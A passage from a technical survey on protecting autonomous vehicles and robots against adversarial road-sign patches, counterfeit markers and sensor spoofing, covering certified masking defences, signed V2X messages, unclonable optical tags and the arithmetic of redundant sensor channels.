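Older images of a sign could reveal a sticker that was added before the car arrived. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) proposes comparing the sign with street photographs from earlier years and taking a majority vote. This would override the effect of a new sticker, but it would also override a genuine change of speed limit until the archive was updated.

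A detector can also check whether a sign makes sense as a whole. ContraNet compares what an image appears to mean with the features that led the network to its answer. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it detected counterfeits without text but missed some with text. They still consider this approach promising. A sign reader that gave more weight to lettering would force an attacker to include readable words, making the fake easier for people to notice.

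### The double-masking algorithm

Certified robustness is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change a model's output on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides such proofs for any image classifier by covering parts of the image.

The method starts with a set of square masks arranged so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, each mask has to be at least

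m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 5-pixel patch and masks 5 pixels apart, that means 9-pixel masks. The standard set has 36 masks in a grid of six by six. The program then classifies an image as follows:

1. It makes 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask, and classifies them all.
2. If all the copies get the same label, it returns that label.
3. If they don't, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set to it in turn. If all the resulting two-mask copies get the same label as the copy they came from, the program returns that label.
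4. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier read a stop sign as a yield sign. The classifier might label 35 of the 36 copies "yield" and only one, in which the mask hides the patch, "stop". The program adds second masks to that copy, still gets "stop" every time, and returns "stop" despite the 35 "yield" labels.

### Why agreement between masked copies is a proof

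To certify a test image, researchers use a clean version whose correct label they know. They classify it with every pair of the 36 masks, including each mask paired with itself, which makes 36 × 37 ÷ 2 = 666 combinations. If the classifier is right every time, they certify the image.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch of the permitted size. In any copy where a mask hides the patch, the image is identical, pixel for pixel, to the clean image with the same mask. The classifier has already labelled that version correctly, so the program can't return a wrong label at any step:

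- In step 2, at least one mask hides the patch and its copy gets the correct label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 3, suppose a copy has a wrong label. One of the second masks hides the patch, and that two-mask copy gets the correct label. This breaks the agreement, so the program rejects the wrong label.
- Step 4 could return a wrong label only if the majority were wrong. But then the copy whose mask hides the patch would be in the minority. Every second mask would leave its label correct, so the program would already have returned that label in step 3.

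The proof makes no assumption about what is printed on the patch or how the attacker designed it, so it holds against adaptive attackers as long as they use a single patch of the permitted size.

### Clean and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the defended model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the proof also holds, so it is a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack. Xiang and colleagues measured both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a new design and PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, also on ImageNet. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of 43 types of German road sign.

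| Method | Images | Largest patch (share of image) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Road signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
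| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | Road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser hardly affects ordinary accuracy, which is 84.8% for the undefended classifier. Its main drawback is that it is slow. The version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy against a 2% patch was only 44.3%.

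Road signs are harder to certify because a single mask can hide the digits or symbol that distinguish one sign from another. Saxena and colleagues found that a small classifier trained in the ordinary way had an error rate of about 3% with masks near the edge, but 50% to 59% with the four masks over the centre. None of the 651 images of speed-limit signs received a certificate.

Their remedy, mask-aware training, uses images covered by pairs of the same masks, including extra examples with masks over the centre. In their tests against computed patches, an ordinary classifier was right 76.6% of the time. Adding PatchCleanser lowered this to 74.6%, but PatchCleanser with mask-aware training raised it to 85.7%. They designed the patches to fool the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0%.

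Mask-aware training also has a drawback for speed limits, since it teaches the classifier to name a limit when part of the number is hidden. The earlier sticker study instead recommended that a system report a limit only if it can see the digits that distinguish it from other limits.

### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

A PatchCleanser certificate applies to a clean test image, but a car can't determine whether its camera image is clean. Zhou and colleagues prove that masking methods like this one can never certify an image in which a patch has already changed the classifier's answer. Certification requires the classifier to give the same label with and without masks, but for this image it gives the wrong label without a mask and the right one when a mask hides the patch. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but the car gets no confirmation that the label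 is safe to use.

MRCert can provide that confirmation for some patched images by applying up to four masks at once. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches covering about 0.5% or 2% of the image. Among the images where the patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger one. PatchCURE could certify none of them. The trade-off is that MRCert has lower certified accuracy on clean images, as the table shows.

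A more modest guarantee is that the program will raise an alarm if a patch has changed its answer, though it may not recover the right one. This is easier to prove. In a comparison by Xiang and colleagues, an older alarm method called Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which extends such guarantees to images that earlier methods couldn't certify. However, anyone with a suitable sticker can trigger the alarm at will, which is a serious weakness in a car without a driver to take over.

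Proofs are less developed for detectors, which have to find objects as well as label them. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified methods against one known attack on the detector YOLOv3. DetectorGuard scored 68.5 and ObjectSeeker 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet, which offers no proof. These scores measure performance against that attack and are not certified guarantees. ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches.

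### What a certificate leaves out

The patch in the road-sign study covers 2.4% of the image. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the image, the patch is a square about 12 cm across. Someone who can reach the sign can easily use a bigger sticker, and the ordinary stickers tested on German signs covered up to 20% of the surface. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter.

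Certified accuracy depends on the shape and number of patches as well as their area. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on 500 ImageNet photographs, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. The tape that fooled two Teslas, for example, was a strip, not a square. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single square of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certified no images against two patches that each covered about 4.6% of the image.

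A certificate does not protect against a whole counterfeit sign. The correct label for a good copy of a stop sign is "stop sign", so the proof can guarantee only that the car will give the copy that label. Projected light, infrared light and glare need separate defenses because they can change the entire sign at once, leaving no clean area for the masks to expose. The road-sign certificate also assumes that a detector has already found the sign, so it does not protect against attacks that hide the sign from the detector.

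### How accurate an attack detector has to be

Even a mediocre detector can help a robot if attacks are frequent. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, studied robots that locate themselves by matching the current view with stored pictures of known places. They used recorded images to simulate a robot moving through an office and a campus at either of two speeds. In each zone, one speed carried a 10% chance of attack per image and the other a 70% chance, but the robot didn't know which was which. After ten alarms from the detector, it tried each speed for ten images and kept the one with fewer alarms.

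A detector that caught 75% of attacks and raised false alarms on 25% of normal images roughly halved the average position error. With one recognition method, the error in the office fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres. A detector that was right only half the time gave no consistent improvement. The largest errors, more than 30 metres in the office, hardly changed even with the best detectors. Malone and colleagues simulated the detectors by setting their error rates, and they altered the image data digitally. The study therefore shows how accurate a detector would have to be but doesn't explain how to build one.

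The result depends on how common the attacks were. At a fixed speed, an attack affected about 40% of images on average. Out of 100 images, a detector that is 75% accurate on both attacked and clean images would raise about 30 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so two out of three alarms would be correct. The robot also based its decision on many alarms and risked little by changing speed.

Attacks on road signs are presumably far rarer. If one sign in a million is under attack and the detector gives a false alarm for 1% of normal signs, the expected number of false alarms per attack is

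0.01 × 999,999 ≈ 10,000

Even if the detector never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. At the 25% false-alarm rate that was good enough for the robot, the detector would raise 250,000 false alarms per attack. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for false alarms to be no more common than attacks.

Requiring several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in successive images of a sign were independent. With independent errors and a 1% false-alarm rate per image, three false alarms in a row would happen about once in a million times. But a sign that causes one false alarm is likely to cause more. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per sign, a car that passes 100 signs a day would get about one false alarm a day. That is rare enough for the car to examine the sign more closely after each alarm, but too often for it to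 brake hard each time.

When attacks are rare, a defence that slightly lowers accuracy on clean images can also cause far more errors than there are attacks, even if it never raises an alarm. In the road-sign study, the undefended classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images, and the one with mask-aware training and PatchCleanser was right on 93.7%. If the same rates applied to whole encounters on the road, and one encounter in a million involved an attack, the defence would cause about 55,000 extra misreadings for every attack. Reading each sign in several images would probably remove many of these errors, but Saxena and colleagues tested only single images.

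## Authenticating markers and signals

A defence program that looks for patches will miss a good copy of a genuine sign, because the copy has none. To detect the copy, a machine has to authenticate the sign by checking its issuer, content, place and time. A home-made stop sign has the wrong issuer, and a speed limit of 30 repainted as 80 has the wrong content. A genuine stop sign moved to another street is in the wrong place, and a roadworks notice left up after the work has ended is out of date.

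### What a printed signature proves

A digital signature can prove the issuer and the content. A highway department would keep one number secret, its private key, and publish a matching public key. To sign a message M, such as "speed limit 30", it reduces M to a short fingerprint called a hash, H(M), and calculates

σ = Sign(private key, H(M))

where σ is the signature. A car uses the public key to check that σ matches M. Changing one digit of M breaks the match, and nobody can practically calculate a new signature without the private key.

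An ordinary fiducial marker holds too little data for a digital signature. Even a compact method, Ed25519, produces signatures of 512 bits, while the AprilTags described earlier hold 36 or 41. A QR code has enough room, but a camera has to be close to read it. In *Secure Location-Aware Authentication and Communication for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Shoghi Ghalehshahi, Hadidi and colleagues (2020) calculated that a QR code holding only a 32-byte public key has to be 82 mm wide for an 8-megapixel camera with a 30-degree field of view to read it from 3 metres. The required width is proportional to the distance, so a code readable from 30 metres would be about 82 cm wide, as big as a road sign. A signature is twice as long as the key and would need an even larger code.

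*Encrypted Transfer of Traffic Sign Information for Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (Karaaslan, Zakaria and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding to each sign an invisible patch, made with ultraviolet-reflective material, that carries an encrypted hash. The car compares the patch with its own reading of the sign. If stickers make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, the two do not match, and the car warns the driver or takes a safe action by itself. A patent, *System and cryptographic hardening method for traffic signal verification*, describes a similar code, in which each sign has a random identity number that the issuer encrypts and then digitally signs.

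Neither kind of code proves that a sign is being displayed at the intended place or time. A photograph of a signed code contains the same bits as the original, so the signature on a reprint is still valid. Ultraviolet material makes copying harder, but only for people who can't get the material. A forger without the private key can reuse only messages that the authority has issued, but this is a weak limit because the forger could copy one genuine stop sign and put the valid-looking copy on a motorway.

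### Binding a signature to a place

To stop a copy of a sign from working elsewhere, the issuer can include the original sign's position, the direction of traffic it applies to and an expiry date in the signed message. The car then accepts the sign only if the signature is valid, the date hasn't passed and the signed position matches its own. A copy in another street fails the position check, and the forger can't change the position without invalidating the signature.

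The patent *System and Method for Detecting Traffic Pole Attacks for Vehicles* describes a way to authenticate the poles that hold signs. The car works out where it is and looks up which pole should be there. It then receives digitally signed data about the pole and its sign from a transmitter, checks the signatures and compares the data with the stored record. Because a transmitter sends the data, the camera doesn't have to read a dense code from far away.

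The position check depends on the car's own position being accurate, so an attacker who can also falsify the satellite signal could make a copied sign pass the check. Road crews would need a new signature each time they moved a temporary sign, and a bus or a drone has no fixed position to sign.

### Markers that change at agreed moments

The electronic bus-roof tag that Li proposes is meant for a moving vehicle. It works as follows:

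1. As the bus approaches a junction, it asks the roadside units there to start locating it by its tag.
2. If the units' cameras find more than one vehicle with the tag, the units report the confusion to the bus.
3. The bus displays a different tag and sends the units its code.
4. The units treat the vehicle showing the new tag as the bus and the others as impostors.
5. An impostor might watch the bus and copy each change. To prevent this, the bus and the units synchronise their clocks and agree on a moment when the bus will change its tag and the cameras will take a picture.

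Because of the last step, an impostor who copies the new tag has to see it and display it before the cameras take their picture. An impostor who guesses instead has a 1 in 586 chance of being right with the AprilTag family of 587 codes, and two changes in a row reduce this to about 1 in 340,000.

The scheme depends on the radio link. If an impostor can read the new code before the agreed moment, both vehicles will change together, so the bus has to encrypt that message. The units also need to confirm that the message came from the bus, but Li's short note doesn't specify how. The bus changes its tag only after the cameras report a duplicate. If something hides the real tag, the cameras detect only the false one and report no duplicate, so the tag stays the same. Changing the tag at every junction would fix this.

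Li reports no experiment, but the screens themselves are practical. In *AprilTags 3D*, other robots could keep tracking boats while the tags on the boats' screens changed.

### Materials that resist copying

A fixed marker can also be hard to copy because of its material. Researchers in Luxembourg and elsewhere make markers from cholesteric spherical reflectors, microscopic balls of liquid crystal that reflect a narrow band of wavelengths back towards the light source. The reflected light is circularly polarised, meaning its electric field rotates in one direction. A robot takes one image through a filter that passes this light and another through a filter that blocks it, then subtracts the second from the first to remove the background and leave the marker. If the reflectors work in ultraviolet or infrared, people barely notice the marker or can't see it.

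*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* describes two ways to read such a marker. From several metres away, a camera captures only the overall pattern, such as an ArUco code. Under magnification, the image shows hundreds of separate spheres reflecting light to one another in coloured patterns. The spheres' arrangement arises by chance during production, and even the manufacturer can't repeat it. Security researchers call such an object a physical unclonable function.

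Only a close view proves that a marker is the original. Repainting one of these markers is much harder than repainting a printed one, because the change has to match the wavelength and polarisation of the reflections. But someone with the production equipment could cover the genuine marker with a new one that has the same overall pattern, and a robot reading it from a distance would accept it. *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* suggests having a dedicated robot inspect the markers closely at regular intervals. With daily inspections, a fake put up at a random time would go undetected for 12 hours on average. The paper also suggests checking each marker against its neighbours, or adding a second hidden pattern at another wavelength.

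Arenas, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Artifact Authenticity with Unclonable Optical Tags*, worked out the close inspection in detail, for valuable goods such as paintings:

1. The seller photographs the tag under magnification, and a trusted reading device turns the images into a list of numbers, ω.
2. The device derives a secret, R, from ω, along with some helper data that reveal nothing about R. It sends the helper data and a hash of R to a registry and deletes the rest.
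3. A buyer later photographs the tag again. Light and focus have changed, so the new list, ω′, differs slightly from the old one. The device uses the helper data to correct small differences and calculates R′.
4. The device accepts the tag if the hash of R′ matches the stored hash.

The hashes match only if

max |ωᵢ − ω′ᵢ| ≤ δ

so no number in the list may differ by more than the tolerance δ. Each exchange with the registry includes fresh random numbers, which prevent an attacker from replaying an old reply.

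The researchers tested the method on images of 30 tags, adding artificial noise to imitate repeated photographs. It accepted 93.75% of genuine tags and none of the 600 mismatched pairs. If the pairs were independent, the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 0.5%. False rejections are the more obvious problem for a robot on patrol. It would reject about 62 of every 1,000 genuine markers, so it would need to photograph a suspect marker several times before reporting it. The security proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the reading device. Arenas and colleagues expect the protection to fail if an attacker can feed stored pictures to the device.

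In *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers*, Tourani, Avşar and colleagues (2026) built ArUco markers from the same material and tested how well robots can read them. With a polarising filter on an ordinary depth camera, markers 7 cm wide were readable from about as far away as printed ones 6 cm wide. Reading took 21 to 105 milliseconds, depending on the equipment. In near darkness, at a distance of 1 metre, the camera read an infrared version in 14 of 18 images and a printed marker in only one. That comparison favours the infrared marker, because it had its own infrared lamp and the printed one had no extra light. The tests didn't include the microscopic fingerprint, so they don't show whether the markers resist forgery.

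Arizona State University is offering to license another unpowered marker, meant for drones in cities. Skysong Innovations' *Enhancing Urban UAV Operations with Multi-Dimensional Fiducial Markers* (2025) claims tamper resistance and identity verification and mentions field tests, but it gives no results and doesn't explain the method.

### Signed messages from vehicles and traffic lights

Radio messages have room for signatures and can change every second, so they suit traffic lights better than any print does. Chen (2026), in *Comparison of Credential Management Systems*, describes the systems for signing road messages in North America, Europe and China. They differ in detail but have the same main steps:

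1. An authority gives each approved vehicle or roadside unit an enrolment certificate, which serves as its long-term identity. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to an approved device.
2. The device uses this certificate to request others, which it will use for signing messages.
3. To send a message, the device signs it with its private key and identifies the certificate it used.
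4. The receiver obtains the sender's public key from the certificate and checks the signature.

In Europe and China, certificates normally contain the public key itself. North American certificates contain a value from which the receiver reconstructs the key, which made checking slower when Chen ran all three systems on in-vehicle units.

A roadside unit can sign a message that names the junction, the lane, the colour and the time. A printed patch beside the lamp or a laser aimed at the camera can't change that message. The receiver accepts it only if

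0 ≤ t − t₀ ≤ Δ

where t is the present time, t₀ is the time in the message and Δ is the longest delay allowed. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that timestamps and expiry dates let receivers catch replayed messages, while the signature check keeps out devices that no authority has enrolled.

An attacker might also relay a message by immediately retransmitting it in another place. A relayed message can arrive within the time limit, so the car has to check the junction named in the message against its own position. The signature also doesn't prove that the lamp matches the message, because a faulty controller could send a correctly signed "green" while the lamp is red.

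### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

Anyone who steals a private key can sign messages as its owner until receivers stop accepting the certificate. *Automated Road Traffic Congestion Detection and Alarm Systems* (2016) describes the usual protection, a hardware security module. This tamper-resistant component stores the keys and calculates the signatures itself, so the keys never have to leave it. It also supplies a trustworthy time for the timestamps.

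If a thief gets a key, the authority can revoke its certificate by adding it to a published list, but this protects only the vehicles that have received the list. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that frequent updates use a lot of bandwidth and are hard to get to moving vehicles in time. Short-lived certificates limit the damage even if the list never arrives. If a certificate lasts a week and the authority refuses to renew it, the thief can use it for a week at most. Vehicles already use short-lived certificates under changing pseudonyms so that they are harder to track, although frequent changes mean more certificates to store and distribute.

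The authorities' own certificates last much longer. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) warns that an attacker with the root authority's key would effectively control the whole system. It also considers future quantum computers that could work out a private key from the public one. Under its assumptions, certificates valid for more than 177 days would be at risk with today's signature methods, so the scheme uses quantum-resistant signatures for long-lived certificates.

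Signatures don't stop an approved device from sending false information. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* explains that a hijacked vehicle, or one with tampered sensors, can report a false position or hazard in a message that passes every cryptographic check. A hardware security module doesn't help, because it signs whatever data the vehicle gives it. Receivers have to compare each message's content with other evidence, as the checks on shared perception do.

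### Matching a message to a visible sender

A signed message doesn't show which of the vehicles in view sent it. *Vision-Based Two-Factor Authentication & Localization Scheme for Autonomous Vehicles* (Alsoliman, Levorato and Chen, 2021) describes a car that sends an emergency-braking message while claiming another car's position. The car behind that position brakes needlessly, and the car following it may hit it.

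Shoghi Ghalehshahi and colleagues propose that each vehicle display its public key as a QR code. Other vehicles read the code with their cameras and store the key and the vehicle's position for a minute. When a signed message arrives, the matching key shows which vehicle sent it. If the sender is out of sight, neighbours that can see it may confirm the message. The researchers tested the system only in simulation. Like any printed marker, the code can be copied, and a second car displaying the copy would appear to be the sender. *Vehicle Authentication via Monolithically Certified Public Key and Attributes* (2015) proposes certificates that also list features of the vehicle that others can sense. A copied certificate would then fail on a vehicle whose features differ from those listed, but would still pass on one that closely matches them.

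Alsoliman and colleagues use light instead of print. The sender includes a random one-time number in its radio message and flashes the same number with its headlights. The receiver accepts the vehicle as the sender only if the two numbers match and arrive almost together.

An attacker could record the flashes and repeat them. The first defence is to start both transmissions so close together that an attacker has no time to react. The second is to time each flash for the end of the receiving camera's exposure, so that a copy falls into the next image. The sender must then know exactly when the camera takes each picture, which seems feasible with one receiver but hard on a street with many cameras.

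Speed is another limit. The proposed coding uses two images per bit, so an ordinary camera recording 30 images a second can receive 15 bits a second. A 16-bit number takes just over a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 14 metres. The flashing should also be too fast for people to see, at 200 times a second or more, which an ordinary camera can't follow directly. Alsoliman and colleagues left solving this problem and building a test system to future work.

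In *A Security Protocol for Vehicle Platoon Verification Using Optical Camera Communications*, the leading car in a platoon, a closely spaced line of cars, sends a key through its taillights. The follower's camera records both the key and the car sending it, so the follower can be sure that its radio link is with the car ahead. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Optical Camera Communications for Platoon Verification* (2024) shows that existing LED taillights and a built-in camera, such as the one in a Tesla Model 3, are enough for this. The check took less than six seconds on a highway, even in rain or low sun. That is fast enough for forming a platoon but far too slow for authenticating an emergency-braking message.

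Light alone doesn't authenticate a message, although an attacker has to be in view to send one. *Security vulnerabilities of IEEE 802.11p and visible light communication based platoon* simulated platoons that used both radio and light. Adding light limited what outside attackers could do, but falsified and replayed messages still worked. *Asynchronous Tracking, Optical Communication and 3D Motion Capture using Event-based Sensors* (2026) suggests that flickering LED beacons could identify passing bicycles and cars, and that the need for line of sight makes fraud harder. But without a signature or a one-time number, anyone who can see a beacon could record its code and reuse it.

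The beacon design uses an event camera, which is fast enough to receive a full signature because each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen. In *Experimental Demonstration of Event-based Optical Camera Communication in Long-Range Outdoor Environment*, Sumino, Ishii and colleagues (2025) sent data from an LED at 60,000 bits a second over 200 metres and 30,000 over 400 metres, with fewer than one wrong bit in 1,000. At the slower rate, a 512-bit signature takes 17 milliseconds, compared with 34 seconds for headlights and an ordinary camera. With one error per 1,000 bits, only about 60% of signatures would arrive intact, so the sender would have to repeat signatures or add error correction. A traffic light could in principle sign its state through its own lamp, but Sumino and colleagues tested only communication.

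### The remedies compared

The table assumes that keys are secret and that senders are honest.

| Remedy | Threats it stops | Threats that remain | Range and equipment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in a printed code | Counterfeit, alteration | Replay, relay, removal | About 3 m for a small code; ordinary camera | Proposal |
| Signature bound to a place and an expiry date | Counterfeit, alteration, replay or relay elsewhere | Removal, unless the car has a list of signs | As above, or a transmitter on the pole; reliable position | Proposal (patent) |
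| Adjustable AprilTag | Counterfeit, replay; relay if the picture comes soon enough | Removal | View of one junction; screen, roadside camera and secure radio | Proposal |
| Cholesteric marker read from a distance | Most alteration | Counterfeit with the same material, removal | Several metres; polarising filter, sometimes a special lamp | Prototype |
| Cholesteric marker inspected closely | Counterfeit, alteration, transfer to another object | Anything between inspections | Close contact; magnifying camera and registry | Proof of concept |
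| Signed radio message | Counterfeit, alteration, late replay; relay if the message names the place | Removal by jamming | Radio range, without line of sight; radio unit and certificates | In use |
| Public key displayed on a vehicle, with signed radio | Alteration, messages from unseen impostors | A copied code, removal | About 3 m for an 8 cm code; camera and radio | Simulation |
| One-time number sent by headlights and radio | Counterfeit, replay; relay if the timing is tight enough | Removal | Line of sight; lights, camera and radio | Proposal |
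| Key sent by taillights | Impostors elsewhere on the road | Relay by a car in between, removal | The car ahead; existing lights and camera | Prototype tested on a highway |

Removal is the hardest threat for authentication to address, because a covered sign or a jammed radio leaves nothing to check. A machine can notice the loss only if it expects a signal, either because its map shows one there or because it had been receiving messages at regular intervals.

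Signatures give little protection while many genuine signals still lack them. As long as most genuine stop signs have no signed code, a car can't reject a sign for lacking one, so a forger can leave it off. A warehouse operator can avoid this problem by replacing every marker in a weekend and programming the robots to ignore the old kind. A country with millions of road signs would need years to replace them, and its cars would have to accept unsigned signs until almost all had been replaced.

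## Cross-checking signals and acting safely when they conflict

Cars will have to accept road signs without cryptographic signatures for years, but they can check what the camera detects against a second source, such as a map or a laser rangefinder. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the sources and on how often they fail together.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a machine has two channels that report whether there is a stop sign ahead. Each channel misses 10% of real signs and reports a sign in 10% of the places that have none, and their errors are independent. If the machine stops when either channel reports a sign, it misses a sign only when both channels do, in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, but it stops needlessly in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of places without a sign. If it stops only when both channels report a sign, it misses 19% of signs and stops needlessly in 1%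 of places without one.

With three channels, the machine can act when any two agree. Both error rates are then

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

These figures describe chance errors, but an attacker chooses which channel fails. If a machine has n channels and acts when at least k of them report a sign, an attacker must deceive k channels to fake a sign and n − k + 1 to hide one.

| Rule | Real signs missed | False signs accepted | Channels to deceive to hide a sign | Channels to deceive to fake a sign |
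|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1% | 19% | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two | 19% | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2 | 2 |

With two channels, making one kind of attack harder leaves the other as easy as before. Three channels protect against both kinds of attack, but less well once an attacker controls one channel. If that channel always reports a sign, a false report from either of the other two will stop the machine, and the rate of needless stops rises from 2.8% to 19%. Robot teams that vote on one another's reports face the same trade-off.

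### Failures that channels share

A common-cause failure is one cause that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and two neural networks trained on the same photographs may misread the same sticker. Engineers often estimate the effect by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures also affects the other channel. If each channel misses a share q of signs, both miss about

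βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 10% and a tenth of the failures shared, the result is 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 1.8% instead of 1%.

The same proportion of shared failures increases the number of signs both channels miss by a much larger factor when each channel is accurate. If each misses one sign in 1,000, two independent channels would both miss one in a million. If they shared a tenth of their failures, they would both miss about one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, a designer therefore gains more by making the channels less alike than by making each one more accurate.

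Channels differ more when an attacker needs a different kind of access to deceive each one. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) include a proposal to check traffic reports from phones against street cameras. An attacker who fakes a traffic jam by inventing hundreds of slow-moving phones can't use the same method to make the cameras show one.

### Maps against signs

Speed limits are the most familiar case of a camera and a map checking each other. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars sold there to include intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the limit. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 lets carmakers take the limit from road signs, roadside transmitters, a digital map or a combination of these. Drivers can override the system or switch it off. Detailed rules adopted in 2021 require a car to show the correct limit over at least 90%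 of the distance driven in a road test.

A car that barely meets the 90% pass mark could show the wrong speed limit for 1,200 km if driven 12,000 km in a year. A particular car may do much better, but individual errors can be large. The BMW mentioned earlier displayed 80 mph in a 30 mph area.

If a camera and a map each had the correct speed limit over 90% of the distance, with independent errors, both would be right over 81% of it. Exactly one would be wrong over 18%, so the two would conflict there, and both would be wrong over the remaining 1%. Nearly all of the conflicts would have innocent causes, such as an outdated map or a sign meant for a parallel road, so a car can't treat every conflict as an attack.

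Known error rates help to decide which source to believe. If the map is wrong over a share m of the distance and the camera over a share s, then when exactly one of them is wrong, the chance that it is the map is

m(1 − s) ÷ [m(1 − s) + s(1 − m)]

Suppose a car's map is wrong 8% of the time and its camera 2% of the time. If these are ordinary, independent errors, then when exactly one of the two is wrong, the camera is right about 81% of the time, so the car should usually believe it. This calculation doesn't hold for a forged sign, which makes the camera wrong every time at a place the attacker has chosen.

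A car could instead obey the lower of the two limits. A forged high limit would then have no effect unless the map was also wrong, but a forged 5 km/h sign would still slow the car. The map could reduce this risk by giving a plausible range for each type of road, so that a car on a motorway would need more evidence before slowing to 5 km/h. Real temporary limits are often low, though, so the range can't be very narrow.

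Maps can also help check lane markings. A method by Sato, Wang and two co-authors, listed in NDSS's *Accepted Papers, Demo Papers, Posters and Lightning Talks for VehicleSec 2024* (2024), uses a public map to detect attacks meant to steer a car off the road. Roads change shape less often than speed limits change, so an old map is still useful for this. It can expose a false bend on a straight road, but when the car's position is accurate only to within a metre or so, it can't show that the car has drifted half a metre within its lane.

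### What lidar and radar can confirm

Lidar and radar measure the distance to objects, but neither normally detects the colour of a traffic light or the digits on a flat sign, so they are much better at checking whether an object exists than what it means.

| False signal | What a map can contribute | What lidar or radar can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit stop sign | No sign recorded at that spot | Detects a solid board, which supports the fake |
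| Altered speed limit | The limit previously recorded | Little, because the digits are flat |
| Stop sign that the camera misses | A sign expected at that spot | May detect a board but not its meaning |
| Red light that the camera reads as green | The position of the light | Nothing about its colour |
| Person projected onto the road | Nothing | Measures only the road surface |

Carmakers disagree about how many types of sensor a car needs. According to Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026), Tesla relies on cameras alone, Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types, and neither approach recognises unusual situations reliably.

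Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, stops some attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that attacks that fooled lidar-only systems by injecting false objects into the lidar data didn't disrupt systems that also used a camera. They then designed an attack that took the camera into account, and all eight widely used algorithms they tested were vulnerable to it. A camera shows an object's direction much more precisely than its distance, so if lidar reports a false object in the same direction as a real one, the camera's view doesn't contradict it.

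Fusion may also not give every sensor equal weight. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), which used simulators and recorded driving data, found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety where the system relied mainly on lidar. In such a car, the camera would presumably also give little protection against an attack on the lidar. The study found that a fusion method designed with security in mind made attacks less successful.

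An attacker may also make the camera and lidar agree on the same mistake. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a physical object that both sensors miss, a deliberate common-cause failure. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the opposite, making camera and lidar data agree on an object that doesn't exist. They changed the data directly, so their work shows that the fusion software would accept consistent false data, but not that someone at the roadside could easily produce it. In their wider review, Khan and colleagues also simulated combined infrared and lidar spoofing, and concluded that attackers can exploit "the very redundancy meant to ensure safety".

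Some physical attacks deceive only the lidar. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against roadside reflections that make lidar report an obstacle in a car's path. The attacker needs no electronics and no access to the car. Even if the camera shows an empty road, a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will stop. A car that brakes only when both do won't stop for the false obstacle, but it could hit a real obstacle that one sensor misses.

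Reflections can also make a robot misjudge its own position. The attack in *MirrorDrift* (2026) works only close to the robot's path, and wind would make it hard to sustain outdoors. The study recommends adding either more lidars or sensors that reflections affect less, such as satellite positioning and wheel sensors.

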